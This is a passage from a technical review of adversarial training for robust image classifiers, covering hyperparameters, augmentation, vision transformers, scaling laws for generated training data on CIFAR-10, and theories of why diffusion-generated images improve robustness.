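Raising β from 5 to 8 lowered clean accuracy by 0.87 points and did not improve robust accuracy. Raising it from 2 to 5 improved robust accuracy by only about a point. Someone who cares about clean accuracy can therefore choose a β of 3 and lose little robustness.

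Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to about 0.9 and divides the rest among the other classes, which discourages overconfident predictions. A smoothing of 0.1 raised clean accuracy from 90.40% to 91.12% and robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35%. Increasing the smoothing to 0.4 removed nearly all of the gain in robustness.

### Batch size

In earlier tuning without extra data, a batch size of 128 worked best for CIFAR-10. When Wang's group trained with 5 million generated images, robust accuracy rose with batch size, from 63.90% at 128 to 65.21% at 512 and 65.50% at 2,048. They used the same learning rate for all sizes, so a different rate might change the order.

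The batch-size figures probably come from runs longer than the 400 epochs the paper states. Elsewhere, the paper gives 64.05% for 400 epochs with the same number of images and a batch size of 512, and its results for 800 epochs are much closer to the batch-size figures.

Training with a batch size of 2,048 makes only a quarter as many updates per epoch as training with a batch size of 512. In 400-epoch runs with 20 million images, the larger batch size gave 63.69% and the smaller one 64.27%, although the ratios of original to generated images also differed slightly. Large batches seem worthwhile mainly in long runs.

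### Weight averaging

After every update, the trainer moves the averaged weights θ̄ a small step toward the current weights θ:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.995, the latest 200 updates make up 63% of the average. At a batch size of 512, 200 updates are about two epochs.

Rebuffi and colleagues proposed that weight averaging helps most when the networks being averaged are about equally good. Under robust overfitting, later networks are worse than earlier ones, and the earlier ones count for less and less in the average. In the experiments without extra data, the averaged WRN-28-10 still lost robust accuracy late in training. Adding 500,000 photographs from Tiny Images prevented robust overfitting, and averaging then raised accuracy further.

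### Augmentation

CutMix replaces part of one training image with part of another. Earlier groups had found no benefit from such augmentation in adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues got a clear gain by combining CutMix with weight averaging. They argue that CutMix prevents the drop in robust accuracy late in training, so the averaging combines a series of good networks.

With extra images, the gain from CutMix depends on network size. The last row of the table comes from Wang's group, and the other rows come from Rebuffi's.

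| Network | Extra images | Robust accuracy, padding and cropping | Robust accuracy, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | none | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| WRN-70-16 | none | 57.17% | 60.07% |
| WRN-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | 63.05% | 62.06% |
| WRN-70-16 | 500,000 photographs | 65.88% | 66.56% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 60.73% | 60.73% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million, DDPM | 63.58% | 64.20% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, EDM | 63.35% | 62.81% |

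CutMix adds about 3 points without extra images. With extra images, it either doesn't help the smaller network or makes it worse, and it adds a little over half a point for the larger one. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the smaller network already lacks the capacity to use all the extra images, so altered copies of them only hurt its performance.

Wang's group also tested Cutout, AutoAugment, RandAugment and IDBH, a method designed for adversarial training. None beat ordinary padding, cropping and flipping in robust accuracy. All these tests used WRN-28-10, so they do not rule out a small benefit for larger networks.

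### Other small datasets

The recipe also works on other datasets with a few changes. Wang's group used a β of 6 for SVHN and 8 for TinyImageNet. The networks in the table are WRN-70-16 for CIFAR-100 and WRN-28-10 for the others.

| Dataset | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | none | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 million | 70.21% | 38.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 million | 75.22% | 42.67% |
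| SVHN | none | 92.87% | 56.83% |
| SVHN | 1 million | 95.19% | 61.85% |
| SVHN | 50 million | 95.56% | 64.01% |
| TinyImageNet | none | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 million, generator trained on TinyImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 million, generator trained on ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

The rows without generated images come from earlier DeepMind work with somewhat different settings, so the table gives only the approximate size of each gain.

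On TinyImageNet, a generator trained on the dataset itself added less than 2 points, while one trained on the much larger ImageNet, which includes images from outside TinyImageNet, added nearly 10. Wang's group used a higher share of original images with the TinyImageNet generator (0.4 instead of 0.2), as one would expect for a weaker generator.

### Vision transformers

All the networks described so far are convolutional. A vision transformer (ViT) instead divides an image into small patches and relates every patch to every other. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images and tends to overfit small datasets. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 with Wang's 50 million generated images.

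They kept the TRADES loss, weight averaging and a mix with 80% generated images. But they replaced SGD with the Lion optimizer, lowered β to 3, and dropped early stopping, so they could also train on the validation images.

Their ViT-B/2, which uses patches of 2 by 2 pixels, needed the Lion optimizer to perform well. It reached 94.35% clean accuracy with Lion but only 75.06% with SGD. To check whether Lion alone explained their results, they also trained a WRN-28-10 with it and got 67.42% robust accuracy, only 0.11 points more than Wang's group got with SGD.

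| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

ViT-B/2 has about a third as many parameters as WRN-70-16 and was slightly more robust after the same number of epochs. ViT-L/2, which is about as large as WRN-70-16, was 1.5 points better. Training five times as long accounts for much of the headline result of 74.97%, and the table doesn't include a WRN-70-16 trained for 10,000 epochs for comparison. At the speed that Wu and colleagues report, 10,000 epochs would take about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

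The group also varied the share of generated images in 1,000-epoch runs of ViT-B/2, measuring accuracy under 40-step PGD instead of AutoAttack. Accuracy was 56.85% with only original images and 73.56% with only generated ones. It was highest, at 73.77%, when 90% of the images were generated, and was 73.52% at 80%. Wu and colleagues interpret the best result at 90% as a sign that transformers need more data than convolutional networks. The drop to 56.85% without generated images is much stronger evidence for this than the 0.25-point difference between 80% and 90%.

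Transformers also tolerated more label smoothing. Their robust accuracy was 70.98% with a smoothing of 0.4 and 71.07% with 0.1.

### ImageNet

ImageNet already has over a million labeled photographs, so there is less need for generated images. Sehwag's group gained almost nothing from them at 64 by 64 pixels.

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) found a much larger gain at full resolution. They generated 4 million images with LightningDiT, a recent diffusion model, and trained two networks with and without them. The networks were ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Both started from DINOv3 weights, which were pretrained without labels. They trained for 100 epochs with the Lion optimizer, a 3-step PGD attack and a β of 10. The table gives averages over three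 runs, with a budget of 4/255.

| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | none | 71.91% | 49.40% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% | 54.34% |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 73.75% | 51.62% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% | 54.88% |

The gains of 4.9 and 3.3 points are far larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was at most 0.44 points. Pretraining can't explain the gains, since the networks trained with and without generated images started from the same weights. Pretraining does affect accuracy, however, as a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch reached only 48.06%.

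The benefit did not always carry over to a different kind of attack. Huang and colleagues also tested the networks with an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, which they had not used in training. The generated images raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy from 40.01% to 43.54% but lowered ViT-B/16's from 53.26% to 50.75%. A gain under the training budget is therefore no guarantee of a gain under another one. (The paper's main proposal is to use the diffusion model's internal features as well, which improved all of these results.)

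### Signs of trouble

Given the experiments above, the causes below are the most likely for several common, recognizable problems, but a run can have more than one problem.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy under attack peaks early and then falls | Too few generated images, or images that are too alike | Generate more; if a million don't help, change the generator |
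| Validation accuracy is still rising at the end | Too few updates, especially with large batches | Train longer or use smaller batches |
| More generated images bring no gain | The run is too short to use them, or the network is too small | Compare the number of images drawn with the number available, then train longer or use a larger network |
| Robust accuracy is lower than without generated images | A poor generator with too large a share of each batch, or wrong labels | Raise the original share and check the labels |
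| Clean accuracy falls and robust accuracy stays the same | β is too high | Try values from 3 to 5 |
| A transformer's clean accuracy stalls far below that of a convolutional network | SGD does not suit the transformer | Switch to Lion |
| Training with Lion becomes unstable | The learning rate is too high | Halve the learning rate and double the weight decay, which worked for Wu's WRN-28-10 |

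## Setting the number of images, the model size and the compute

Larger networks and larger image sets both raise robust accuracy, but they draw on the same computing budget. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many trained models, help divide that budget by predicting the loss from quantities such as network size and the number of images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and included the quality of the generated images as an input.

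### The training runs

The group generated seven sets of images with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. Five sets came from EDM with 5, 6, 7, 10 and 20 sampling steps. One came from PFGM++ (FID 1.76), a close relative of diffusion models, and one from DG (FID 1.65), which uses a discriminator to correct a diffusion model's steps. The EDM sets with 5, 6 and 10 steps contain 30 million images each, and the other four sets contain 100 million each.

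The group then trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images per run. They mostly followed Wang's recipe, but used no original images and trained each network on each generated image only once, apart from occasional repeats. The results therefore reflect the value of new images rather than of repeated training on old ones. They measured the TRADES loss, with a β of 5, on CIFAR-10 test images after 40 steps of PGD.

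### The fitted formula

Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of images seen in training and F their FID. With the fitted constants filled in, the main formula is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

The first term is the loss due to the limited size of the network, and the second is the loss due to the limited number of images. Doubling N or D shrinks the corresponding term by about 15%. The third term is the loss that remains however large N and D become.

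FID appears twice in the formula, so a higher FID raises the loss floor and shrinks the part of the loss that more images can remove. The table shows the calculated size of both effects.

| FID | Floor | Drop in loss from 5 million to 100 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hypothetical) | 0.48 | 0.142 |
| 1.65 | 0.56 | 0.108 |
| 2.48 | 0.59 | 0.100 |
| 6.79 | 0.67 | 0.080 |

As with Sehwag's bound, sampling more images can't make up for a poor generator, so with a poor generator, extra compute is better used on a larger network. When the group read the best combination at each compute budget directly from the training curves, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.73 for the worst images and 0.56 for PFGM++ images.

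The group first fitted the formula to 40 runs on DG images, and then fitted its two FID exponents to runs on three EDM sets. The fitted formula also predicted the losses on PFGM++ and six-step EDM images, which the group had left out of the fit. It works poorly when the fit includes the worst set, which has an FID of 35.54. Below roughly 2 million images, it wrongly predicts a lower loss for images with an FID of 1.65 than for perfect ones, so it should not be used below 5 million images, the number in the smallest runs.

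For this reason the group also fitted a more complex formula that describes all seven sets. In this formula, the benefit of more images levels off sooner when their FID is high.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications. For these networks, Bartoldson and colleagues found that

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822 \cdot N \cdot D$$

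with an error of at most 1% across all their runs. The usual rule for language models has a 6 in place of 7,822. Most of the difference comes from convolution, which applies each weight at many positions in an image. In a WideResNet, the average works out at about 145 positions, with one multiplication and one addition at each. The rest comes from adversarial training, where one update costs as much as 27 forward passes through the network:

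- The ten PGD steps cost 20, since each needs a forward pass and an equally expensive backward pass.
- The attack also needs one forward pass on the clean images.
- The TRADES loss needs two more forward passes, one on clean and one on attacked images.
- The final backward pass covers both sets of images and costs 4.

An ordinary training update costs about 3 forward passes, so adversarial training is about nine times as expensive per update.

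The best earlier WideResNet from Wang's group had 267 million parameters and saw 100 million images (2,000 epochs of 50,000). Its training compute was

$$7822 \times (2.67\times10^{8}) \times (1.00\times10^{8}) \approx 2.1\times10^{20} \text{ FLOPs}$$

For the same budget, a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters can see

$$\frac{2.1\times10^{20}}{7822 \times (7.9\times10^{7})} \approx 3.4\times10^{8} \text{ images}$$

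or about 340 million. Bartoldson's group trained this network on 349 million, so the budgets match to within about 3%. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network, and each prediction takes less than a third of the compute.

According to the formula with an FID of 1.65, the smaller network raises the first term from 0.064 to 0.085, but the additional images lower the second from 0.109 to 0.082. The loss falls by about 0.005. To convert loss into accuracy, the group fitted a straight line to the DG runs:

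$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The predicted gain is then about 0.4 percentage points, less than the measured 0.9. The two runs also differed in their training images. Bartoldson's group drew on all three of its best image sets and used one original image for every seven generated ones, while Wang's group used one for every four. Stronger evidence for the smaller size comes from the several networks Bartoldson's group trained at this budget. Robust accuracy rose as the networks shrank and the image sets grew.

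The successful network lies in a region that the group excluded from the fit. The group dropped runs with both fewer than 100 million parameters and more than 10 million good images, because very small networks did worse on large sets than the formula predicted. Including those runs changed the constants only slightly.

The exact network size matters little. A network half the optimal size needs about 2.2 times as many images to reach the same loss, but this takes only about 10% more training compute and halves the compute needed for every later prediction. A network somewhat smaller than the optimum is therefore a better choice for a classifier that will be used heavily. As the compute budget grows, the optimal network size and number of images given by the formula increase at nearly the same rate. With ten times the compute, the optimal network is about 3 times as large and is trained on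 about 3.3 times as many images.

### The largest runs

The table compares the main results. The FLOPs come from the rule above.

| Training | Parameters | Images seen | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million | 2.1·10²⁰ | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 349 million | 2.2·10²⁰ | 93.11% | 71.59% |
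| Generated images only | 316 million (inferred) | 300 million | 7.4·10²⁰ | 93.27% | 71.7% |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 1.4·10²¹ | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The WRN-94-16, which set a new record on the leaderboard, was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. The generated images included only 300 million different ones, 100 million each from EDM, PFGM++ and DG, and training went through each set up to one and a half or two times. One image in eight was an original from CIFAR-10, so each of the 50,000 originals appeared about 1,250 times.

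This run used nearly seven times as much compute as Wang's and gained 3.0 points. The formula predicts a gain of 2.9, which is close given that the network was larger than any used in the fit and was trained on five times as many images.

The network trained only on generated images used each of 300 million images once. It still beat Wang's network by a point, but the paper's lists of networks and image sets imply that it had 316 million parameters, in which case it used about 3.5 times as much compute as Wang's. WRN-82-8, which was trained with original images too, was practically as robust and took much less compute. The result therefore shows that a very robust classifier can be trained without original images in its batches, but not that leaving them out has no drawbacks. The generators had also been trained on the original images.

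All these networks are WideResNets, and other designs may need different constants. Wu's ViT-L/2, which reached 74.97%, is smaller than the WRN-94-16 and was also trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. It used only 50 million distinct generated images, a sixth as many as the WRN-94-16, so repeating good images several times seems acceptable.

### Other scaling studies

A slightly earlier study found much smaller gains from extra compute. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, loss, activation function, number of PGD steps and length of training. The best robust accuracy at each level of compute grew as the 0.01 power of FLOPs. At that rate, ten times the compute raises an accuracy of 60% to 61.4%.

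Every network in these experiments trained either without generated images or with the same million from Gowal's group. Extra compute therefore could not increase the number of images, and the term for that number in Bartoldson's formula could barely shrink. Under the 0.01 power, Bartoldson's sevenfold increase in compute would have added 1.4 points to Wang's result rather than 3.0. Debenedetti and colleagues saw that accuracy rose faster with compute when generated images were available, and they recommended more research on extra data.

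Their best network reached only 60.14%. They trained a WRN-70-16 with what they believed were the same settings as Gowal's group, but got 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58% and could not find the cause. This 3.7-point gap is larger than most of the effects a scaling law is supposed to predict, so the law's constants may be specific to one group's code.

More recent studies of vision models have measured other kinds of robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against changes such as geometric masks, color shifts and image corruption. These attacks do not use the model's gradients and have no perturbation budget. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters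 with a 13.4-point drop. Larger models had usually been trained on more data, and when the researchers fitted both factors together, the effect of data fell to about 0.5 points.

This result may not contradict Bartoldson's advice to increase both equally, because the fit has no term for data quality. DINOv2 models, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, beat many models trained on billions of images from the web. Zimmerli and colleagues also compared models that differed in design and training method, so the small coefficient does not show that more images of equal quality would help little in adversarial training.

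Larger language models may need relatively less compute to defend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, for adversarially trained text classifiers, the compute needed to keep attack success below 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size, so it became a smaller share of pretraining compute.

### The predicted ceiling

If N and D grow without limit, only the floor is left. For perfect images the floor is 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 89.8% on the straight line. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and images. They estimated that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

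The ceiling is a long extrapolation. Their largest run used about 10²¹ FLOPs, so the estimate covers a further factor of nearly a billion, and no generator has an FID of 0. The result also depends on which of the two formulas is used:

| Formula | Ceiling at FID 1.65 | Ceiling at FID 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main formula | 84% | 90% |
| Formula in which poor images level off sooner | 79% | 87% |

These figures are for the 40-step PGD attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about one percentage point lower, so its ceiling with the images available in 2024 would be about 78–83%.

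The group built a floor on the loss into both formulas, and the fit sets only its height. The group's direct fit to the training curves has no floor, and for PFGM++ images it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ FLOPs, below the main formula's floor of 0.56 for the same images. Converting loss to accuracy adds more uncertainty. The line used for the conversion fits the observed runs very well, but it would give an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero, so it must bend somewhere, and nobody knows whether it still holds at a loss of 0.48.

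### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

One possible reason for a real ceiling is that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their 73.71% network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. They later did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

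The group counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. The invalid images make up 28% of the network's errors and about 7% of the whole test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, for example "dog" when the original photograph showed a horse. The other invalid images no longer showed any class clearly.

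If people classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, the average rater would score 90.46% on the full test set, close to the predicted ceiling of 89.8%. The group took this agreement as support for both numbers. But the raters also made mistakes on the clean versions. Their average accuracy on the attacked images was about 64%, which the paper describes as 25% lower than on the clean ones. That implies roughly 300 to 400 mistakes on clean images, compared with about 950 on attacked ones, so perhaps a third or more of the shortfall from 100% is not due to the attack. Many CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognize even when clean, and *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that human annotators did not agree on a single label for more than a third of them.

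The study also used only three raters, all from one team, and they knew that the pictures had been attacked. The attack targeted the network rather than the raters, so 90.46% doesn't measure how robust people are. The study covers one dataset, one budget and one network, and an attack on a different network would produce different images.

Removing the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. The raters examined only images that the network got wrong, so the network's score could not have gone down. To correct the benchmark fairly, raters would also have to check the images that the network got right.

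Other evidence that a change of 8/255 can alter what people see is informal. According to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), a lecture audience shown several attacked images and a short list of classes chose the class the attacker intended. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers recognized more than 80% of images attacked at 8/255 as altered. The change is therefore often visible, but people can notice it and still recognize the object in the image.

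Even if networks and people have similar ceilings, they may fail on different images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two classes each image showed. Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers about half the time. Their average had to be 50%, because exactly one classifier in each pair could match any given answer, but none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images matched individual people's answers 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

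## Why images from a generator trained on the same dataset help

A diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10 uses the same 50,000 images as the classifier, but adding its generated images to the classifier's training data can work about as well as adding new photographs. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with 100 million DDPM images and reached 66.10% robust accuracy. The best earlier WRN-70-16 they list, which was trained with additional real photographs, reached 65.87%.

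### The information puzzle

Let P be the true distribution of labeled images, which nobody knows, S the training set drawn from it, and G the generated set. The generator makes G from S and some random numbers, without any further access to P. The three therefore form a chain, P → S → G, and the data-processing inequality applies:

$$I(P;G)\;\le\; I(P;S), \qquad I\big(P;(S,G)\big)=I(P;S)$$

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. (P counts as random because it is unknown.) The puzzle is that, by the equation on the right, someone who already has the training set learns nothing more about real images from any number of generated ones.

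The generator's random numbers don't help, because they are unrelated to the data distribution P. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes this point about synthetic data in general. Pseudo-labels don't help either if the classifier that assigns them learned from the same training set. New information about P can come only from outside that set. In the TinyImageNet experiment by Wang's group, for example, a generator trained on the larger ImageNet gave a much bigger gain than one trained on TinyImageNet.

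### Why a benefit is still possible

The inequality limits what a perfectly rational observer could work out from the data. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) states this condition when it introduces the rule. A neural network classifier trained for a few hundred epochs is not perfectly rational, so it may fail to extract everything the original images contain. The generator may also rest on correct assumptions that the classifier lacks.

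The Gaussian model used by Schmidt's group shows how assumptions can help. Suppose a generator estimates the class mean θ* by the average w of n labeled examples, then produces new examples by adding noise to w or −w. A classifier that averages infinitely many of these examples recovers w, so it gains nothing.

Now suppose the generator's designer knows that every coordinate of θ* is 1 or −1, and rounds each coordinate of w to the nearer of the two. With d = 3,072, σ ≈ 3.7 and n = 100, the mean squared error of each coordinate of w is about 0.14 before rounding. Rounding gets about 99.6% of the coordinates exactly right and cuts the error to about 0.014. The averaging classifier cannot round, but if it trains on the new generator's examples, it benefits from the designer's correct assumption without any more real data.

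The assumptions behind a diffusion model are harder to list. Its network is usually convolutional, it learns to remove noise of many strengths, and its designers arrived at these choices by trying many alternatives on images. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* argues that synthetic data can be effective only if the process includes an outside signal related to the source. Human knowledge built into a generator could be such a signal.

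Limited learners can benefit even without an outside signal. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

$$I_V(X\to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y\,|\,X)$$

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family V achieves when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest achieved without X. The difference between them equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, but processing X can increase it when V is restricted. For example, an encrypted message and its plain text contain equal Shannon information about the sender's plans, since unlimited computing power could turn one into the other, but decrypting the message increases the information available to a reader who can't break the code.

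*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole datasets. Its examples of cases that classical information theory handles badly include synthetic data and AlphaZero, which learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules of the game alone. The paper proposes a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. The area under the training-loss curve above its final value gives a rough estimate of this measure. The measure does not depend on any particular task, so a high value would not guarantee a more robust classifier.

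Adversarially trained networks fall short of the ideal reasoner. In robust overfitting, for example, further training on the same images lowers a network's robust accuracy on test images. The inequality therefore leaves plenty of room for generated images to help, and the remaining question is how they do so.

### Filling the gaps between training images

Gowal and colleagues proposed that useful extra images must be varied and must complement the training set. They should come from the same distribution as the real images without duplicating them. The group then worked out idealized conditions under which training on generated images alone is as good as training on the true distribution. The conditions concern the generator and the standard classifier that labels its images:

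- **Accurate labels.** The standard classifier is right on every realistic image.
- **Accurate distribution.** The generator produces every kind of realistic image exactly as often as it occurs in reality.
- **No adversarial examples.** The generator never produces an unrealistic image that lies within the perturbation budget of a realistic one and that the standard classifier labels differently.
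- **Coverage.** The generator has some chance of producing an image in every region of the realistic set, however small.

For a classifier of limited size, accurate labels and an accurate distribution are enough, because training on generated images is then the same problem as training on real ones. For a classifier of unlimited size, accurate labels, coverage and the absence of adversarial examples are enough, even if most of the generated images are unrealistic. Such a classifier can reduce its robust error on the generated images to zero, and because the generator reaches every region of the realistic set, the classifier's robust error on real images must then be zero too.

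The conditions assume much of what needs explaining. A classifier that is right on every realistic image would already have solved the ordinary classification task, and the conditions don't explain how a generator fitted to 50,000 images could produce images from every region. They describe a best case, which real generators approach to different degrees.

The group's nearest-neighbor test, which ranked the five generators correctly, gives a rough idea of how closely each one approximates the real data distribution. The test also shows whether the generated images are biased toward the training set and how many different test images they come close to.

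| Images | Nearest neighbor in the training set | Nearest neighbor in the test set | Test images reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 49.10% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 48.29% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 39.06% |
| Gaussian fit | 0.13% | 0.22% | 12.24% |
| Mixup | 90.34% | 3.91% | 45.61% |

The last column gives the percentage of test images that are the closest test image to at least one generated image. For real training images, the figure is 52.27%, so DDPM images are spread almost as widely as real ones. DDPM images are also as close to images the generator never saw as to those it learned from, as one would expect if they fill gaps between the training images.

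The equal shares don't exclude all copying, because the 10,000 training images in the comparison are only a fifth of those the generator saw. A generator that did nothing but copy would find its nearest neighbor in the training sample about 42% of the time and in the test set about 22% of the time, a gap of 20 points. For DDPM the gap is 0.1 points with Inception's features. When Gowal and colleagues repeated the analysis with the features of another network, VGG, the shares were 31.20% and 26.39%. DDPM images may therefore lean somewhat toward the training set. (Whether some of them are too close to test images is a separate problem.)

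If the generator fills gaps in the dataset, its images should be able to replace the originals, and good DDPM images can. A WRN-28-10 trained on a million of them and no original images reached 58.43% robust accuracy, compared with 54.44% for one trained on the originals alone. Generated images should also help less when the dataset has fewer gaps. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, 5 million DDPM images raised robust accuracy only from 44.44% to 45.30% for ResNet-152 and from 42.57% to 42.75% for the smaller ResNet-50. But Huang and colleagues later gained 3 to 5 points on ImageNet with a newer generator, so even a million photographs seem to leave gaps that a good generator can fill.

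The neighbor analysis doesn't explain why StyleGAN2 images add so much less robust accuracy than DDPM images, since the two rows in the table are nearly the same. But StyleGAN2 images added more clean accuracy, up to 3.45 points compared with up to 2.05 for DDPM images. Either Inception's features don't capture the differences that matter, or filling gaps is only part of the explanation.

### Variety without realism

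Generated images might also help simply because there are too many for the network to memorize. If so, even unrealistic images should help. Gowal and colleagues tested this with the Gaussian images, the crudest in their comparison.

To make these images, the group used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 200 directions in which the 5,000 training images of a class vary most. They calculated the mean and covariance of the images' coordinates along those directions, drew new coordinates from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance, and turned them back into pixels. The resulting images are very blurry. A standard classifier then labeled them, according to the appendix of the same paper.

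At the best proportion, the Gaussian images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. This result alone is not very strong evidence, because robust accuracy varied by ±0.39 points across ten networks trained without generated images, and the group had tried several proportions. But a range of proportions gave an improvement, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The preprint by Rebuffi and colleagues presented the sufficient conditions under the heading "Randomness is Enough", which the later paper softened to "Randomness might be enough". Even the softer version is rather strong, because the Gaussian images of a class contain real information about it. They preserve its average colors, its typical layout and the ways in which these vary together. The images also fail the coverage condition, taken literally. Before clipping, the generator can only produce images of a class within a 200-dimensional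 slice of a 3,072-dimensional space. The conditions therefore don't strictly account for this result.

Variety seems to be necessary. Wang's group found that robust overfitting persisted with 50,000 generated images and disappeared with 500,000 from the same generator. But a large number of different images is not enough. The Gaussian images gave only about 15% of the gain from DDPM images, and a million images from BigGAN or VDVAE did not prevent robust overfitting. Carmon's group found that random photographs from Tiny Images brought a negligible gain, although they are far more realistic and varied than the blurry Gaussian images. The photographs rarely showed any of the ten classes, while the Gaussian images at least resemble them. That comparison involves different networks, but it suggests that extra images must be related to the classes.

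### Knowledge passed on through labels

The standard classifier that labels the generated images is much more accurate on clean images than the robust network. In Gowal and colleagues' DDPM experiment, the classifier had 95.68% clean accuracy and the robust WRN-28-10 had 85.97%. Training on the classifier's labels for new images teaches the robust network some of what the classifier has learned. Its labels for the original images would add little, because those images already have correct labels. With a class-conditional generator, the robust network learns instead from the generator, which has learned what each class looks like.

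If this explanation is right, better labelers should produce more robust networks, and an experiment with labelers of different accuracy confirmed this. But even a labeler that was wrong about a quarter of the time preserved 59% of the gain from generated images. A WRN-70-16 trained with that labeler's labels reached 59.83% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% without generated images.

Labels also can't explain why some generators help more than others. The same standard classifier labeled the Gaussian and the DDPM images, but the DDPM images helped far more. Good labels increase the benefit, but most of it depends on the images.

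### What a robust model must know about its inputs

In *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) used linear and logistic regression with an ℓ2 attack to study why extra unlabeled data help adversarial training so much more than ordinary training. In their setup, the learner fits an ordinary model to n₁ labeled examples, uses it to label n₂ generated inputs (with random noise added, as in real data), and then trains adversarially on all the data.

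In linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the best ordinary model, θ₀, depends only on how the response follows from the inputs. The best robust model also depends on how the inputs themselves vary:

$$\theta_\varepsilon = \big(I+\lambda_\varepsilon\,\Sigma^{-1}\big)^{-1}\theta_0$$

Here Σ is the covariance of the inputs, and λ_ε is a positive number that depends on the strength of the attack. With λ_ε = 1, the robust model keeps 90% of the weight in a direction where the inputs have a variance of 9, but only 10% where the variance is 1/9. An attack of fixed size can drown out the signal in low-variance directions because it is large relative to how much the inputs vary there. A learner therefore has to estimate Σ to know which weights to shrink, and it can do so from unlabeled inputs.

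The paper's main theorem splits the excess robust risk, the amount by which the trained model's risk exceeds that of the best robust model, into three parts:

$$\text{excess risk} \approx \text{label cost} + \text{generator cost} + \text{cross term}$$

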